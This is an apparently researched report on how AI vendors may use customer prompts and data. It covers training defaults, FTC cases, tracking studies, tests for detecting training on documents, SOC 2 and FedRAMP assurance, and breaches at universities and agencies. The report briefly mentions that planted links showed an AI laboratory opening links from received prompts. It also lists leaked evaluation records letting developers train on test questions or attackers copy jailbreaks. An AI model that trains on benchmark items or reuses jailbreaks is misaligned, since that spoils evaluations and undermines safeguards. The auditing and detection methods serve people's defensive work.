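With planted secrets and links, Dragos caught thieves, and it also caught an AI laboratory opening links from the prompts it had received. A vendor can have perfect security and still use its customers' data in ways they never wanted. Customers mainly worry about five things:

- The vendor may train a model on their text, and the model may later repeat some of it to strangers.
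- It may use the text for product analytics, the study of how people use a service.
- Its employees or contractors may read the text.
- It may share the text with partners, investors or advertisers.
- It may change its terms after the data has arrived, to allow something it had ruled out.

Some of these uses break a promise, and others are lawful because the customer's terms allow them. Lawful uses can still put data at risk. Notion had Fireworks sort customers' conversations to produce usage statistics, and thieves took those conversations.

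### Why a vendor might keep its word

Business contracts for AI services usually forbid training on the customer's data unless the customer agrees. In April 2026, GitHub began training on prompts from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the change excluded accounts provided by organisations, whose data protection agreements still apply.

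A vendor that broke such a contract could also lose customers. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, announced in 2026 that it would use customers' content to improve its AI. GitLab, a competitor, soon tried to win those customers over with an advertisement, *Atlassian will train on your data* (2026), which promises no training on customer data on any GitLab plan. The advertisement suggests that GitLab thinks customers care, but it doesn't show that many of them left Atlassian.

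This incentive can be strong. Suppose a vendor earns $500 million a year from business customers and could gain $2 million by secretly training on their prompts. If discovery would cost it a year of that revenue, training on the prompts loses money on average once the chance of discovery is above 0.4 per cent. Engineers would have to build the system that feeds prompts into training, and any of them could tell a reporter.

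The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can also take a vendor to court. In January 2024 it warned companies that sell access to AI models that they may be liable if they break a promise not to train on customers' data. The warning covers promises made to businesses as well as consumers, whether in terms of service, advertisements or online marketplaces. In earlier cases the FTC had made companies delete models built with unlawfully obtained data, which would hurt a company whose main asset is a model.

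### Why customers doubt it

Training happens on the vendor's computers, so customers can't see which text is used. They also can't see who opens a log. If only a few people at the vendor know it is misusing customer data, the chance of discovery could be below 0.4 per cent.

A vendor that is running out of money has much less to lose. In March 2025 the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, and its customers' DNA data was among the assets for sale. The buyer, a non-profit led by the company's co-founder, promised to follow the existing privacy policies. Customers of a failed AI vendor might get a less careful buyer. US bankruptcy law lets a company drop many of its contracts, which may leave a customer with only a claim for damages alongside other creditors.

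No court or regulator appears to have found in 2025 or 2026 that a major US AI vendor secretly trained on business customers' prompts. This is only somewhat reassuring, because customers have no good way of finding out. The clearest evidence of unwanted use is still the opened links at the laboratory that Dragos watched and at MiniMax.

### New defaults for personal accounts

Vendors have made most of the documented changes openly, through new terms. Training is now the usual default on consumer accounts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appear to train on consumers' chats unless the user objects, and some don't offer a way to object. Four of the six also appear to include children's chats. These findings come from the policies, so they show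 what the companies allow themselves to do but not what they actually do.

In 2025, Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train on consumers' chats unless they opted out. Previously it trained on them only if users had opted in, according to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the coding tool Claude Code through those accounts. Anthropic showed users a pop-up window and gave them until 8 October to choose, after which they couldn't keep using Claude without choosing. For users who allow training, Anthropic keeps chats for five years.

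The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. A chemist who described an unpublished synthesis in June 2025, when chats were not used for training by default, could have brought that conversation under the new terms by asking a follow-up question in the same chat in November.

GitHub's policy of training AI models on Copilot interaction data covered the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, users who had already opted out kept their settings, and GitHub can share the data with its owner, Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. Students and teachers who get the Pro plan free were exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

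GitHub says it doesn't train on code stored in private repositories, but it can train on the prompts, suggestions and snippets from Copilot sessions in those repositories. So even if an organisation's business contract forbids training, its code can still be used for training when an employee uses a personal account. To prevent this, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use Copilot on university code only through licences that the university manages, unless they turn training off and get written approval first.

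### New defaults for business accounts

Atlassian's change matters more to institutions because it covers business customers. The company makes Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, where teams write shared pages. From 17 August 2026 it planned to use material from both to improve its products for all customers, according to Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs*. The defaults depend on the most expensive plan that the organisation has:

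| Highest plan | Metadata | Can the customer refuse? | Content such as pages and task descriptions | Can the customer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | On | No | On | Yes |
| Standard | On | No | On | Yes |
| Premium | On | No | Off | Already off |
| Enterprise | On | Yes | Off | Already off |

Atlassian defines metadata more broadly than usual. It includes phrases, keywords and topics that Atlassian extracts from conversations with its AI assistant, Rovo, if they are common across many customers. A customer on the Standard plan therefore can't stop Atlassian from analyzing its prompts to extract them.

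Atlassian says it removes names and email addresses, combines data from many customers, and leaves out rare phrases that might identify a customer. If a customer opts out later, Atlassian promises to remove its content from the relevant datasets within 30 days and its metadata within 90, and to retrain any models that used them, which few vendors offer to do. But removing names doesn't make a document harmless, because an unpublished method is just as useful to a competitor without its author's name.

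Atlassian excludes government customers but not educational institutions, even those run by a government. A public university on the Standard plan would therefore contribute its Confluence pages unless an administrator changed the setting. Administrators had 90 days to do this before the change took effect, according to Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI*.

The vendors' argument from contracts is weaker than it appears, because a business contract that forbids training today can allow it next year. At Atlassian, the customers who pay the most keep the most control over their data.

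### Sharing that a browser can reveal

Researchers can observe some data sharing directly, because web pages often send data to other companies from the user's own browser. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) created accounts on 20 popular chatbot websites, typed the same question about pregnancy tests into each, and recorded where the browser sent data. Seventeen of the sites sent some data to at least one outside company.

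Three of the sites, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity is a session replay tool that records what happens on a page so the site's owner can watch how people use it. Fifteen sites passed on the chat's web address or identifier, which doesn't contain the conversation but may give access to it if the user has made a share link. Private chat modes, where offered, greatly reduced the tracking.

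These were consumer websites, so the results don't cover how vendors handle requests from businesses' own software. The results also understate sharing, because the researchers couldn't see from the browser what a vendor's servers passed on afterwards. ChatGPT, for example, sent some analytics data to its own address, with fields that relate to two outside analytics companies, and the researchers couldn't see where that data went next. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no outside companies, but Google and Meta have their own analytics and advertising businesses.

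### What the FTC has done about broken promises

In February 2024, a month after its warning about training, the FTC warned in *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) that quietly changing terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes the main principle, that a business that has made privacy promises "cannot then unilaterally renege on those commitments after collecting users' data". The agency had already applied this principle to 1Health, a genetic testing company it accused of widening its data sharing without telling customers. VentureBeat thought the warning came late, since Google had changed its terms in July 2023.

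The word "quietly" may not cover changes that vendors announce in advance, as Anthropic, GitHub and Atlassian all did. But in its January statement the FTC also said that companies risk breaking the law if they use consumer data for a new purpose without "affirmative express consent", and it's doubtful that a setting that is on by default counts as such consent. Both statements are blog posts, which describe how the agency reads the law but don't bind a court.

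The January post also linked to a 2023 case in which the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. According to the complaint, one employee watched thousands of recordings of women before a colleague noticed.

The main recent case is a settlement the FTC announced in March 2026 with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The agency alleged that OkCupid violated its own privacy policy by giving another company nearly three million users' photos, along with location data, and that OkCupid and Match spent years concealing this. The settlement doesn't prove these allegations, but the company that received the photos has since confirmed that it had them.

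That company was Clarifai, a maker of facial-recognition software whose investors included OkCupid's founders. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai asked for the data in 2014, the FTC began to investigate after a newspaper article in 2019, and Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai later said it had also deleted the models trained on them, but did not say how long the models had been in use. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

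OkCupid paid no fine, because the FTC has no power to impose one for this type of violation. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) says the proposed order bars the companies for 20 years from misrepresenting their data practices. The Next Web, citing Venable, reports that it doesn't require them to set up a privacy compliance programme, as many earlier FTC orders did. A vendor weighing the risk of breaking a promise would notice that discovery took five years, that enforcement took another seven, and that the penalty was a ban on further misrepresentation.

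### Testing whether a model saw a document

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training on a document usually makes the model assign slightly higher probabilities to that document's wording. Membership inference tests check for this effect. They are less reliable for predictable documents, such as a standard legal notice, because a model may assign high probabilities to the wording even if it was not trained on that copy.

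Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran an experiment in which they knew which new documents had been used in training. They took OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data and methods are public, and repeated a late stage of its training with some new documents substituted in. They chose these by coin flip, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. They then compared the retrained model with the original, which was trained on the same data apart from these substitutions.

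In 85 per cent of pairs of new documents, training the model once on one document made it more probable relative to its partner than it had been in the original model. The effect was real but too small and uneven to identify individual documents. When the researchers set the test to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unseen documents, it correctly flagged only 3.8 per cent of the seen ones, and a refined version flagged 8.8 per cent.

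Suppose a laboratory runs the first version of the test on 1,000 documents, and the vendor trained on 50 of them. The test would correctly flag about 2 of the 50 and wrongly flag 9 or 10 of the other 950, so about one in six flagged documents would have been used in training. Even this result depends on having an almost identical model that was not trained on the documents, which no customer has. Without a comparison model, none of the tests detected more than 1.6 per cent of the training documents at the same false-alarm rate.

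Detection is easier when a document is repeated in the training data. Among scientific papers, the test detected 6 per cent of those that appeared once, 14 per cent of those that appeared twice, 41 per cent at four times and 79 per cent at eight. The last figures are rough, because they come from only about 100 pairs each. Testing many documents together also helps. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. The same chance required 87 pairs when the comparison was an earlier public version of the model.

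A laboratory could copy this design by writing pairs of very similar documents and flipping a coin to decide which of each pair to send to the vendor and which to keep offline. It would need the probability that the vendor's model assigns to each document, which commercial services rarely provide for text that a customer supplies. If the sent and unsent documents were not very similar, the test could give a false positive. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that a model had never seen with posts from a question-and-answer site, and in more than 99.9 per cent of trials the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on those papers. The model had trained on other papers, which made all scientific papers more probable.

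These figures come from one small model. Larger models usually memorise more of what they read, so the tests may work better on them.

### Planting text that leaves a mark

A customer who plans ahead can plant text that is easier to detect. The simplest marker is a random string or an invented fact, repeated in many documents, which the customer later tries to get out of the model. Developers often remove repeated text before training, however, and may remove the marker with it. Wu and Cao (2026), in *SLIM*, designed a marker that is harder to filter out:

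1. The owner picks an unusual passage and splits it into a short opening and a longer continuation.
2. The owner writes many versions of the passage, each with a reworded opening and a different continuation, and puts them among the documents that the vendor may train on.
3. A model that trains on these versions learns that almost the same opening can lead in many directions.
4. The owner asks the model to continue the original opening 60 times, then does the same with its last three words removed. If the model trained on the marker, its first few words vary unusually widely at the point where the passage was split.

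This test needs only the model's ordinary replies, so a customer could try it on a commercial service. In Wu and Cao's experiments on small models, 16 versions of a passage were enough if the owner could also test the model from before the training. Without that earlier model, they used 64 versions and identified all three marked passages they tried. The threshold they chose would still give a false alarm for roughly one unmarked passage in twenty.

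Their training data held about 100 million tokens, and the models trained on it twice. OLMo 2 1B, which is small by current standards, first trained on 4 trillion tokens, or 40,000 times as many. A customer's 64 passages would be a tiny part of that, so the marker might not survive. It has a better chance if the vendor fine-tunes a finished model on a small set of customer data. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes another method for that situation, with a mathematical limit on false alarms. The method worked on four base models, but it suits someone who owns a whole dataset better than a customer who supplies a small part of one.

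A vendor may have trained on the customer's data even if the marker doesn't appear, because the vendor may have filtered it out or the model may not have retained it. The vendor also may not be to blame when the marker does appear, since a thief could have posted the text online, where the vendor later collected it. A customer should therefore give each vendor a different marker and keep a dated record of what it sent. Planted links, like those Dragos used, take less effort and give results sooner, but they show only that someone opened a link, which can happen without any training.

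### What a SOC 2 auditor can check

An auditor can look at records that customers never see, such as the list of staff allowed to open stored prompts and the log of who opened them. The auditor can compare the two and ask for the reason in a sample of cases. Atlassian says that it limits and monitors how its teams access customers' content, and an auditor could test that claim if the relevant systems were in scope.

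If the audit includes the privacy category, the auditor can also check how the vendor uses personal information. One good test would be to search the training data for chats from a sample of accounts that had refused training. This would probably detect a vendor that trained on every customer's prompts by mistake, but it might miss one that secretly kept a second training set, because auditors rely on the vendor to show them which datasets exist.

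A SOC 2 report can't show what a vendor will do next year, and it doesn't protect customers against uses that the terms allow. A vendor that announces it will train on customers' prompts, and then does so as announced, can get a clean opinion.

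## What is at stake for academic and government data

A SOC 2 auditor checks a vendor against the vendor's own promises. Universities and government departments have made other promises, to research participants, funders and the public, which the vendor may not know about. A vendor can therefore follow its own terms and still leave a customer in breach of a consent form or a funder's rules.

Leaks of academic and government data also often harm people who didn't choose the vendor. A company whose sales plan leaks chose its vendor and can negotiate compensation. If a criminologist's interview with an informant leaks, the informant is in danger, although he never saw the vendor's terms, and no payment can make the interview secret again.

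### Sensitive material in universities

| Material | Possible harm | Main source of the university's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished results | A competitor publishes first, or the university loses a patent | Contracts with sponsors and partners |
| Grant applications under review | A rival gets the idea, and the applicant never learns how | Funders' confidentiality rules |
| Interviews with research participants | Participants face dismissal, prosecution or violence | Ethics approval and consent forms |
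| Student records | Embarrassment, fraud or identity theft | Student-privacy law |
| Export-controlled work | A foreign government gets the technology, and the researcher may face prosecution | Export law |
| Records of AI evaluations | Developers train on the test questions, or attackers copy successful jailbreaks | Agreements with developers, and the evaluator's own rules |

Some of these harms can happen without a theft. The ARC Prize Foundation kept its puzzles away from Claude Fable 5 because the developer itself would have stored them. Other harms depend on when the victim learns of a leak. If someone leaks an invention in breach of confidence, the European Patent Convention gives the inventor only six months to file an application before the leak counts against it, and an inventor who doesn't know about the leak can easily miss that deadline.

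### Duties that a vendor's audit can't meet

The sociology laboratory in the Northmere example may have told its interviewees that only the research team would see their words. That promise is hard to defend once the laboratory uploads the transcripts, even if Northmere deletes them on time. In the US, an ethics board reviewing a study under the federal rules must check that the researchers will adequately protect confidentiality, and researchers generally need the board's approval before they change an approved study. If the board approved a plan to analyse the transcripts on a university server, the laboratory should go back to it before using an AI service.

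Many US health studies also have a Certificate of Confidentiality, which protects identifiable, sensitive information about participants from court orders. But an AI vendor's lawyers can't tell from a chat log that a certificate covers it. If a court ordered the vendor to produce its logs, perhaps no one would invoke the certificate unless the university learned of the order in time.

Funders' rules can forbid an AI tool however secure it is. In June 2023 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, partly because reviewers can't know where a tool will send or save an application. The wording is broad enough to cover a model on the reviewer's own computer, where that concern doesn't apply. The National Science Foundation's December 2023 notice is narrower and forbids reviewers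 from uploading proposals to AI tools that the foundation hasn't approved. UK Research and Innovation told its assessors in 2024 not to use generative AI in their assessments. Funders revise these policies, so reviewers should check the version for their current round.

Owners of controlled datasets set their own security terms. Since January 2025, researchers who get new or renewed access to NIH's controlled human genomic data have had to attest that their systems meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for sensitive but unclassified information. The requirement also covers any outside companies' systems they use. A SOC 2 report is weak evidence that a vendor meets the standard, because the vendor's controls may not match the standard's specific requirements.

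PhysioNet, which distributes hospital records for research, told its users in April 2023 that its data agreement forbids sending some of those records to services such as ChatGPT. It suggested Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as alternatives, and told Azure users to opt out of human review. A researcher who followed that advice in 2023 and used Bedrock could have run into trouble in June 2026, when Anthropic's newest models on Bedrock came with different terms that required customers to turn on "provider data share".

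US export law treats the release of controlled technology to most foreign citizens as an export, even if they are in the US. It exempts unclassified data that stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, so a company can store such a file without exporting it. This exemption generally won't help with an ordinary AI service, which has to decrypt a prompt to process it. Research that scientists are free to publish is mostly exempt from these controls, but a laboratory with a defence contract may not qualify.

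The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets a US university give student records to a vendor without students' consent if the vendor does work that the university's staff would otherwise do. The university must keep direct control over how the vendor uses and maintains the records, which is difficult to show if the university doesn't know which companies receive its prompts.

FERPA's penalties mostly fall on the institution, which can lose federal funding. If a vendor misuses an institution's records, the Education Department can bar it from getting more of them for at least five years. The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that students can't sue under the act.

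### The Canvas breach

Many universities use Canvas, made by Instructure, to post course materials and exchange messages with students. Hackers got into its databases on 29 April and 7 May 2026, and the University of Montana's *Canvas LMS Update* (2026) puts the number of affected schools and universities at 9,000. An extortion group called ShinyHunters said it had the data. Bitdefender's *Instructure confirms breach; millions of Canvas users potentially impacted* cites an early estimate of up to 275 million people affected.

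On 2 May Instructure said it believed the incident was contained. Five days later the same attackers got in through a second vulnerability, according to Instructure's *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026).

Instructure had advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for Canvas in earlier years. To judge how much assurance these gave, a university would need to know whether the audits covered Free for Teacher, a free version of Canvas. Instructure says in its *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) that the attackers exploited a flaw in how Free for Teacher handled support tickets. A vendor may leave a free product out of an audit because no paying customer asks about it, but attackers can still target it.

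The stolen data included usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages. Instructure found no sign that the attackers had taken coursework or passwords. According to its fact sheet, none of the affected fields were intended to hold health or disciplinary information. But people can type anything into a message, just as they can into a prompt, and a student asking for an extension may describe an illness.

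The University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026) shows how long it can take to find out what was in such messages. The university learned on 6 May that the breach had affected it, but Instructure took until September to supply data confirming that the breach involved messages from 2019 to May 2026. The university has since warned a small number of students that they may face a higher risk of identity theft. It also reminds students not to send confidential health information through Canvas.

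If students sent messages at a steady rate over those seven years, deleting each one after a year would have removed about six-sevenths of them before the theft. A university might still need some older messages, to settle a grade dispute, for example, but it could keep those in its own archive.

On 11 May Instructure announced an agreement with the attackers. It said they had returned the data, supplied logs as evidence that they had destroyed it, and promised that nobody would extort Instructure's customers. Portland State University told its students and staff about this in *Cybersecurity Incident*, but said it could not independently verify Instructure's account. Instructure can't fully verify the attackers' claims either, because a deletion log shows at most that somebody destroyed one copy.

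Scroxton (2026), in *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage*, reports that the breach reached 160 universities but appears to have had limited effects in Britain. Maundrill (2026), in *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector*, describes a review by the UK Cyber Monitoring Centre that highlighted the risks of data theft. Private messages may also be misused years later, or without the misuse ever becoming public.

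The official US response was thin. The Education Department's privacy office wrote to Instructure about protecting student privacy on 12 May, according to Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert Ongoing Cybersecurity Incident Involving Canvas Learning Management System* (2026). Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology, who coordinated state leaders' response, recalls in *Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (2026) feeling like "one person holding together a sector". He blames a lack of federal capacity and authority.

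Students can't avoid a compulsory exam the way they can avoid writing private things in Canvas. In October 2026, *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) reported a theft involving Educational Testing Service, which manages testing services for California. The victims were current and former pupils who had taken state-required tests.

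### What officials put into AI tools

A government benefits office holds medical details about people who had to supply them, and a procurement team holds bids that competitors would pay to read. An AI vendor's logs may also show what a department is working on before the department announces it.

Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were not classified, but some were marked "for official use only". His department blocked ChatGPT for most staff but had given him an exception. Automated alerts detected the uploads in August 2025. CISA said that his use was short-term and limited.

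The user himself sent the documents outside the government's systems, which could have happened even if OpenAI's security controls worked perfectly. If he used an ordinary consumer account, the court order in the New York Times case would have required OpenAI to preserve his chats that summer even if he had deleted them.

In a larger disclosure in March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows of information about people who had applied to a housing programme for flood victims. The state announced in October that the disclosure could affect up to 3,000 people.

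Public records laws require governments to keep some of what officials write, so they can't solve this simply by having vendors delete everything immediately. An agency that uses a service with zero data retention may have to store those records itself, and people can then request them. In 2025 New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary.

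### How FedRAMP works

The US government has its own system for checking cloud services, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). It began in 2011 so that agencies could share one security assessment instead of each doing their own. On the older route, called Rev5, a provider usually goes through these steps:

1. It rates the harm that a breach could cause as low, moderate or high. The rating determines how many controls it needs from a government catalogue: 156, 323 or 410.
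2. It finds a federal agency willing to sponsor it, and writes a plan explaining how it meets each control.
3. It hires an outside assessor that FedRAMP recognises. The assessor tests the controls and reports the weaknesses it finds.
4. A senior official at the agency reads the evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This decision is called an authorisation to operate.
5. FedRAMP reviews the evidence and lists the service on a public marketplace. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each makes its own decision.
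6. The provider keeps scanning for vulnerabilities and reporting its progress on fixing them, and an assessor returns every year.

A good service can get stuck at step 2 if no agency wants to spend the time sponsoring it. A newer route called FedRAMP 20x removes that step. According to Schellman, an audit firm that works with FedRAMP applicants, it also replaces much of the control-by-control checking with Key Security Indicators, which focus on what the controls are meant to achieve. Providers submit much of their evidence in a machine-readable format.

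FedRAMP tested the approach at the moderate level in a pilot from November 2025 to March 2026. It received 14 qualifying submissions, and the first services were authorised on 6 March (FedRAMP, 2026). Only a few kinds of provider could apply, including AI services that the government had prioritised.

Rules released in June 2026 sort services into four classes: A for pilots, B for low risk, C for moderate and D for high. The Rev5 route stays open until 11 June 2027, and FedScoop (2026) reports that a 20x pilot for Class D should start between October 2026 and March 2027.

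### How far FedRAMP accepts a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report counts only towards Class A. In *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026), FedRAMP explains that it chose SOC 2 Type 2 as its first test case because agencies already relied on it most often for their own pilots. It also says it knows of concerns about "the quality and reliability of SOC 2 Type II audits". FedRAMP published this on 3 March, 16 days before DeepDelver's accusations against Delve.

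A badge is not enough even for a pilot. Under its current rules, FedRAMP (2026) requires a provider on this route to:

- have completed the SOC 2 audit within the past 12 months, and hand over the whole report with any bridge letter
- supply verified documents about the audit engagement, presumably so that FedRAMP can confirm that the audit took place
- show how it meets seven Key Security Indicators, which cover subjects such as account management, network traffic and the logging of changes
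- check that everything in the application was accurate within the previous seven days
- apply in its own name, because applications from assessors used to cause confusion about who was responsible for them.

FedRAMP also warns applicants that writing "see SOC 2 report" is "not particularly helpful". The provider remains responsible for the accuracy of everything in the application, including material a software company drafted. Those rules address several of the accusations against Delve.

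FedRAMP's Class A still leaves gaps. An independent check of the application is optional. The provider has two years from its first marketplace listing to show that it has scheduled an assessment for a higher class, so the assessment itself may come later. FedRAMP intends Class A for pilots with low or negligible risk, but it doesn't forbid other uses and says only that agencies "should" add protections if they go further.

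### SOC 2 and FedRAMP compared

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | FedRAMP Class A through SOC 2 | FedRAMP Classes B to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the controls? | The vendor, to meet the AICPA's criteria | The vendor, plus FedRAMP's own requirements | The government sets the controls or the security indicators |
| Who pays the assessor? | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| Who sees the result? | Customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement | FedRAMP and interested agencies. The public sees the listing | FedRAMP and interested agencies. The public sees the listing |
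| What happens afterwards? | Usually nothing until the next report, apart from a bridge letter | Quarterly reports, and a deadline for arranging a fuller assessment | Quarterly reports and repeated independent assessments |

The vendor pays the assessor in every case, so FedRAMP assessors also have a reason to please their clients. The main difference is that the government reads the evidence, and the official who authorises a service has to accept the risk formally. A university that accepts a SOC 2 report may have nobody who reads past the auditor's opinion.

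FedRAMP also gives agencies newer information than SOC 2 does. Providers must report every quarter on changes to their services and on vulnerabilities they have decided to accept, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) adds that these reports must list the security incidents providers are required to disclose. Incidents also have separate reporting deadlines. Mondaq's *Leveling Up* (2026) describes a draft that would give providers between six hours and one business day to report in Classes A and B, and as little as 15 minutes in Class D. Under SOC 2, a customer might first learn of an incident from a report published a year later, unless the contract or the law requires earlier notice.

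FedRAMP 20x makes FedRAMP somewhat more like SOC 2. Its indicators describe results and leave much of the method to the provider, as the SOC 2 criteria do. This suits AI services that change every week, but it replaces some of the assessor's checklist with judgment.

### Criticism of FedRAMP

Companies have long complained that FedRAMP is slow and expensive. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that some providers estimated their costs in the millions of dollars. A small AI company may decide that federal customers aren't worth the time and expense, which would leave agencies with fewer services to choose from.

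The more serious criticism is that authorised services still get hacked. In 2023, attackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the State and Commerce departments, whose email ran on a FedRAMP-authorised Microsoft service. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the theft through an alert its own staff had written. A federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine old authorisations.

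FedRAMP has accepted part of this criticism. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, FedRAMP said its old "continuous monitoring" had effectively required only periodic vulnerability scans. The quarterly reports are meant to give agencies more complete information, but most providers have barely started sending them, so there is little evidence yet that they help.

People who commented on the Class A proposal also questioned whether FedRAMP should accept SOC 2 audits. FedRAMP replied that the class is temporary and gives providers a reason to pay for a stricter assessment. It also pointed out that agencies had been approving their own pilots outside the FedRAMP process. Class A is an improvement if those agencies would otherwise have looked only at a SOC 2 badge, but it lowers the standard if they would have waited for a full assessment. FedRAMP gives no figures on how agencies ran those earlier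 pilots, but it says SOC 2 was the outside framework they used most, which supports its argument.

Agencies may also have less freedom to require stronger security. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a May 2026 preview of the rules, forbids agencies to place extra security requirements on a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. Without such a rule, every agency might repeat the assessment, and FedRAMP would save no work. But an agency with unusually sensitive prompts would need a senior official to agree before it could require better protection.

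### Federal rules on training and logs

The US government uses its contracts to restrict AI training on its data. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) is a memo from the White House budget office to federal agencies. It tells them to ensure that contracts permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data, or on the resulting outputs, without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors may collect and keep agency information only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it. The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025.

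It leaves out common commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors. This is a large gap, because an official may use the AI button in a document editor far more often than a specialised AI system.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since written a contract clause that covers AI-enabled document tools. Will (*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use it immediately and that it took effect formally on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't escape it by changing the terms on its website. The vendor must also tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation.

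The clause also covers some of the vendor's suppliers that a SOC 2 auditor can leave out through a carve-out. Subcontractors that handle government data must accept most of the same duties, and hosting and support companies may have access only as far as the contract requires.

Logs were harder to define. GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, a draft from March 2026, counted logs and metadata as government data but excluded technical figures such as processing times, unless they revealed something about how the government used the system. The final clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how it works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. This includes records that are revealing only in combination. For example, a vendor's log might show that a tax office sent thousands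 of long requests in one week, most with attachments from the same industry's trade register. Together, these entries would suggest an investigation, even if no single entry revealed much.

In *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Will reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University who had proposed a similar test, welcomed the clearer definition. She also acknowledged the tension between protecting sensitive information and not deterring vendors. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, thinks parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market. Vendors may also argue that a request log is only technical information, which the final clause excludes from the system's outputs.

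### The British approach

Britain has no central authorisation like FedRAMP's. The National Cyber Security Centre publishes 14 cloud security principles, and each department decides whether a service is safe enough for its purpose. Suppliers on G-Cloud, the government's catalogue of cloud services, largely describe their own security. A department can use a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate as part of the evidence, but it has to decide how much weight to give it.

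British guidance on public AI tools puts much of the responsibility on the individual official. In 2023, the Cabinet Office told civil servants never to enter information that was classified or sensitive, or that revealed what the government intended to do. The last category resembles the American idea of usage context, but the British rule applies before anything reaches a vendor.

This approach lets a department adopt a new AI service quickly and match its checks to the risk, but it depends heavily on the department's skill. In January 2025 the National Audit Office reported that independent reviews of 58 critical government IT systems had found significant gaps in their defences. A department that struggles to secure its own systems may not be a good judge of a vendor's security.

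## What an institution can check and require

A small university office or public agency has nobody like FedRAMP's reviewers to read a vendor's evidence. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025) reports that 63 per cent of institutions have no formal process for managing supplier risk, though SaltyCloud sells software for this and gains from a high figure. But one careful person can do most of the useful checks on a tool in two or three days. The table lists the steps in order of value for effort, with rough times.

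| Step | Time | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out material the task doesn't need | 1 to 2 hours | Harm from any leak or misuse |
| Turn off training and choose the shortest retention setting | 30 minutes | New uses, and the amount a thief gets in a single copy |
| Ask which companies receive prompts and what each one keeps | 1 hour, then a wait | Copies that nobody knew about |
| Read the SOC 2 report | 1 to 2 hours | Trust in controls that nobody tested |
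| Put the vendor's answers in the contract | Half a day | Broken or changed promises |
| Restrict the keys given to the vendor | Half a day | Theft through the vendor's own access |
| Test deletion and rehearse a cut-off | Half a day a year | Forgotten files and slow reactions to a breach |

Sending the vendor less data comes first because it limits what can be exposed even if the vendor breaks its promises, a court orders the vendor to keep everything, or an intruder copies prompts as they arrive.

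### Sorting the data

An office should sort its material by the harm a leak would cause. Three levels are usually enough.

| Harm if a stranger reads it | Examples | Where it may go |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Published papers, public web pages | Any tool the institution allows |
| Cost, embarrassment or a lost lead | Unpublished results, committee papers | Tools with a business contract and a known retention period |
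| Danger to a person, or a way into other systems | Interviews with informants, medical notes, passwords | The institution's own machines, or a hosted tool after a full review. Passwords go nowhere |

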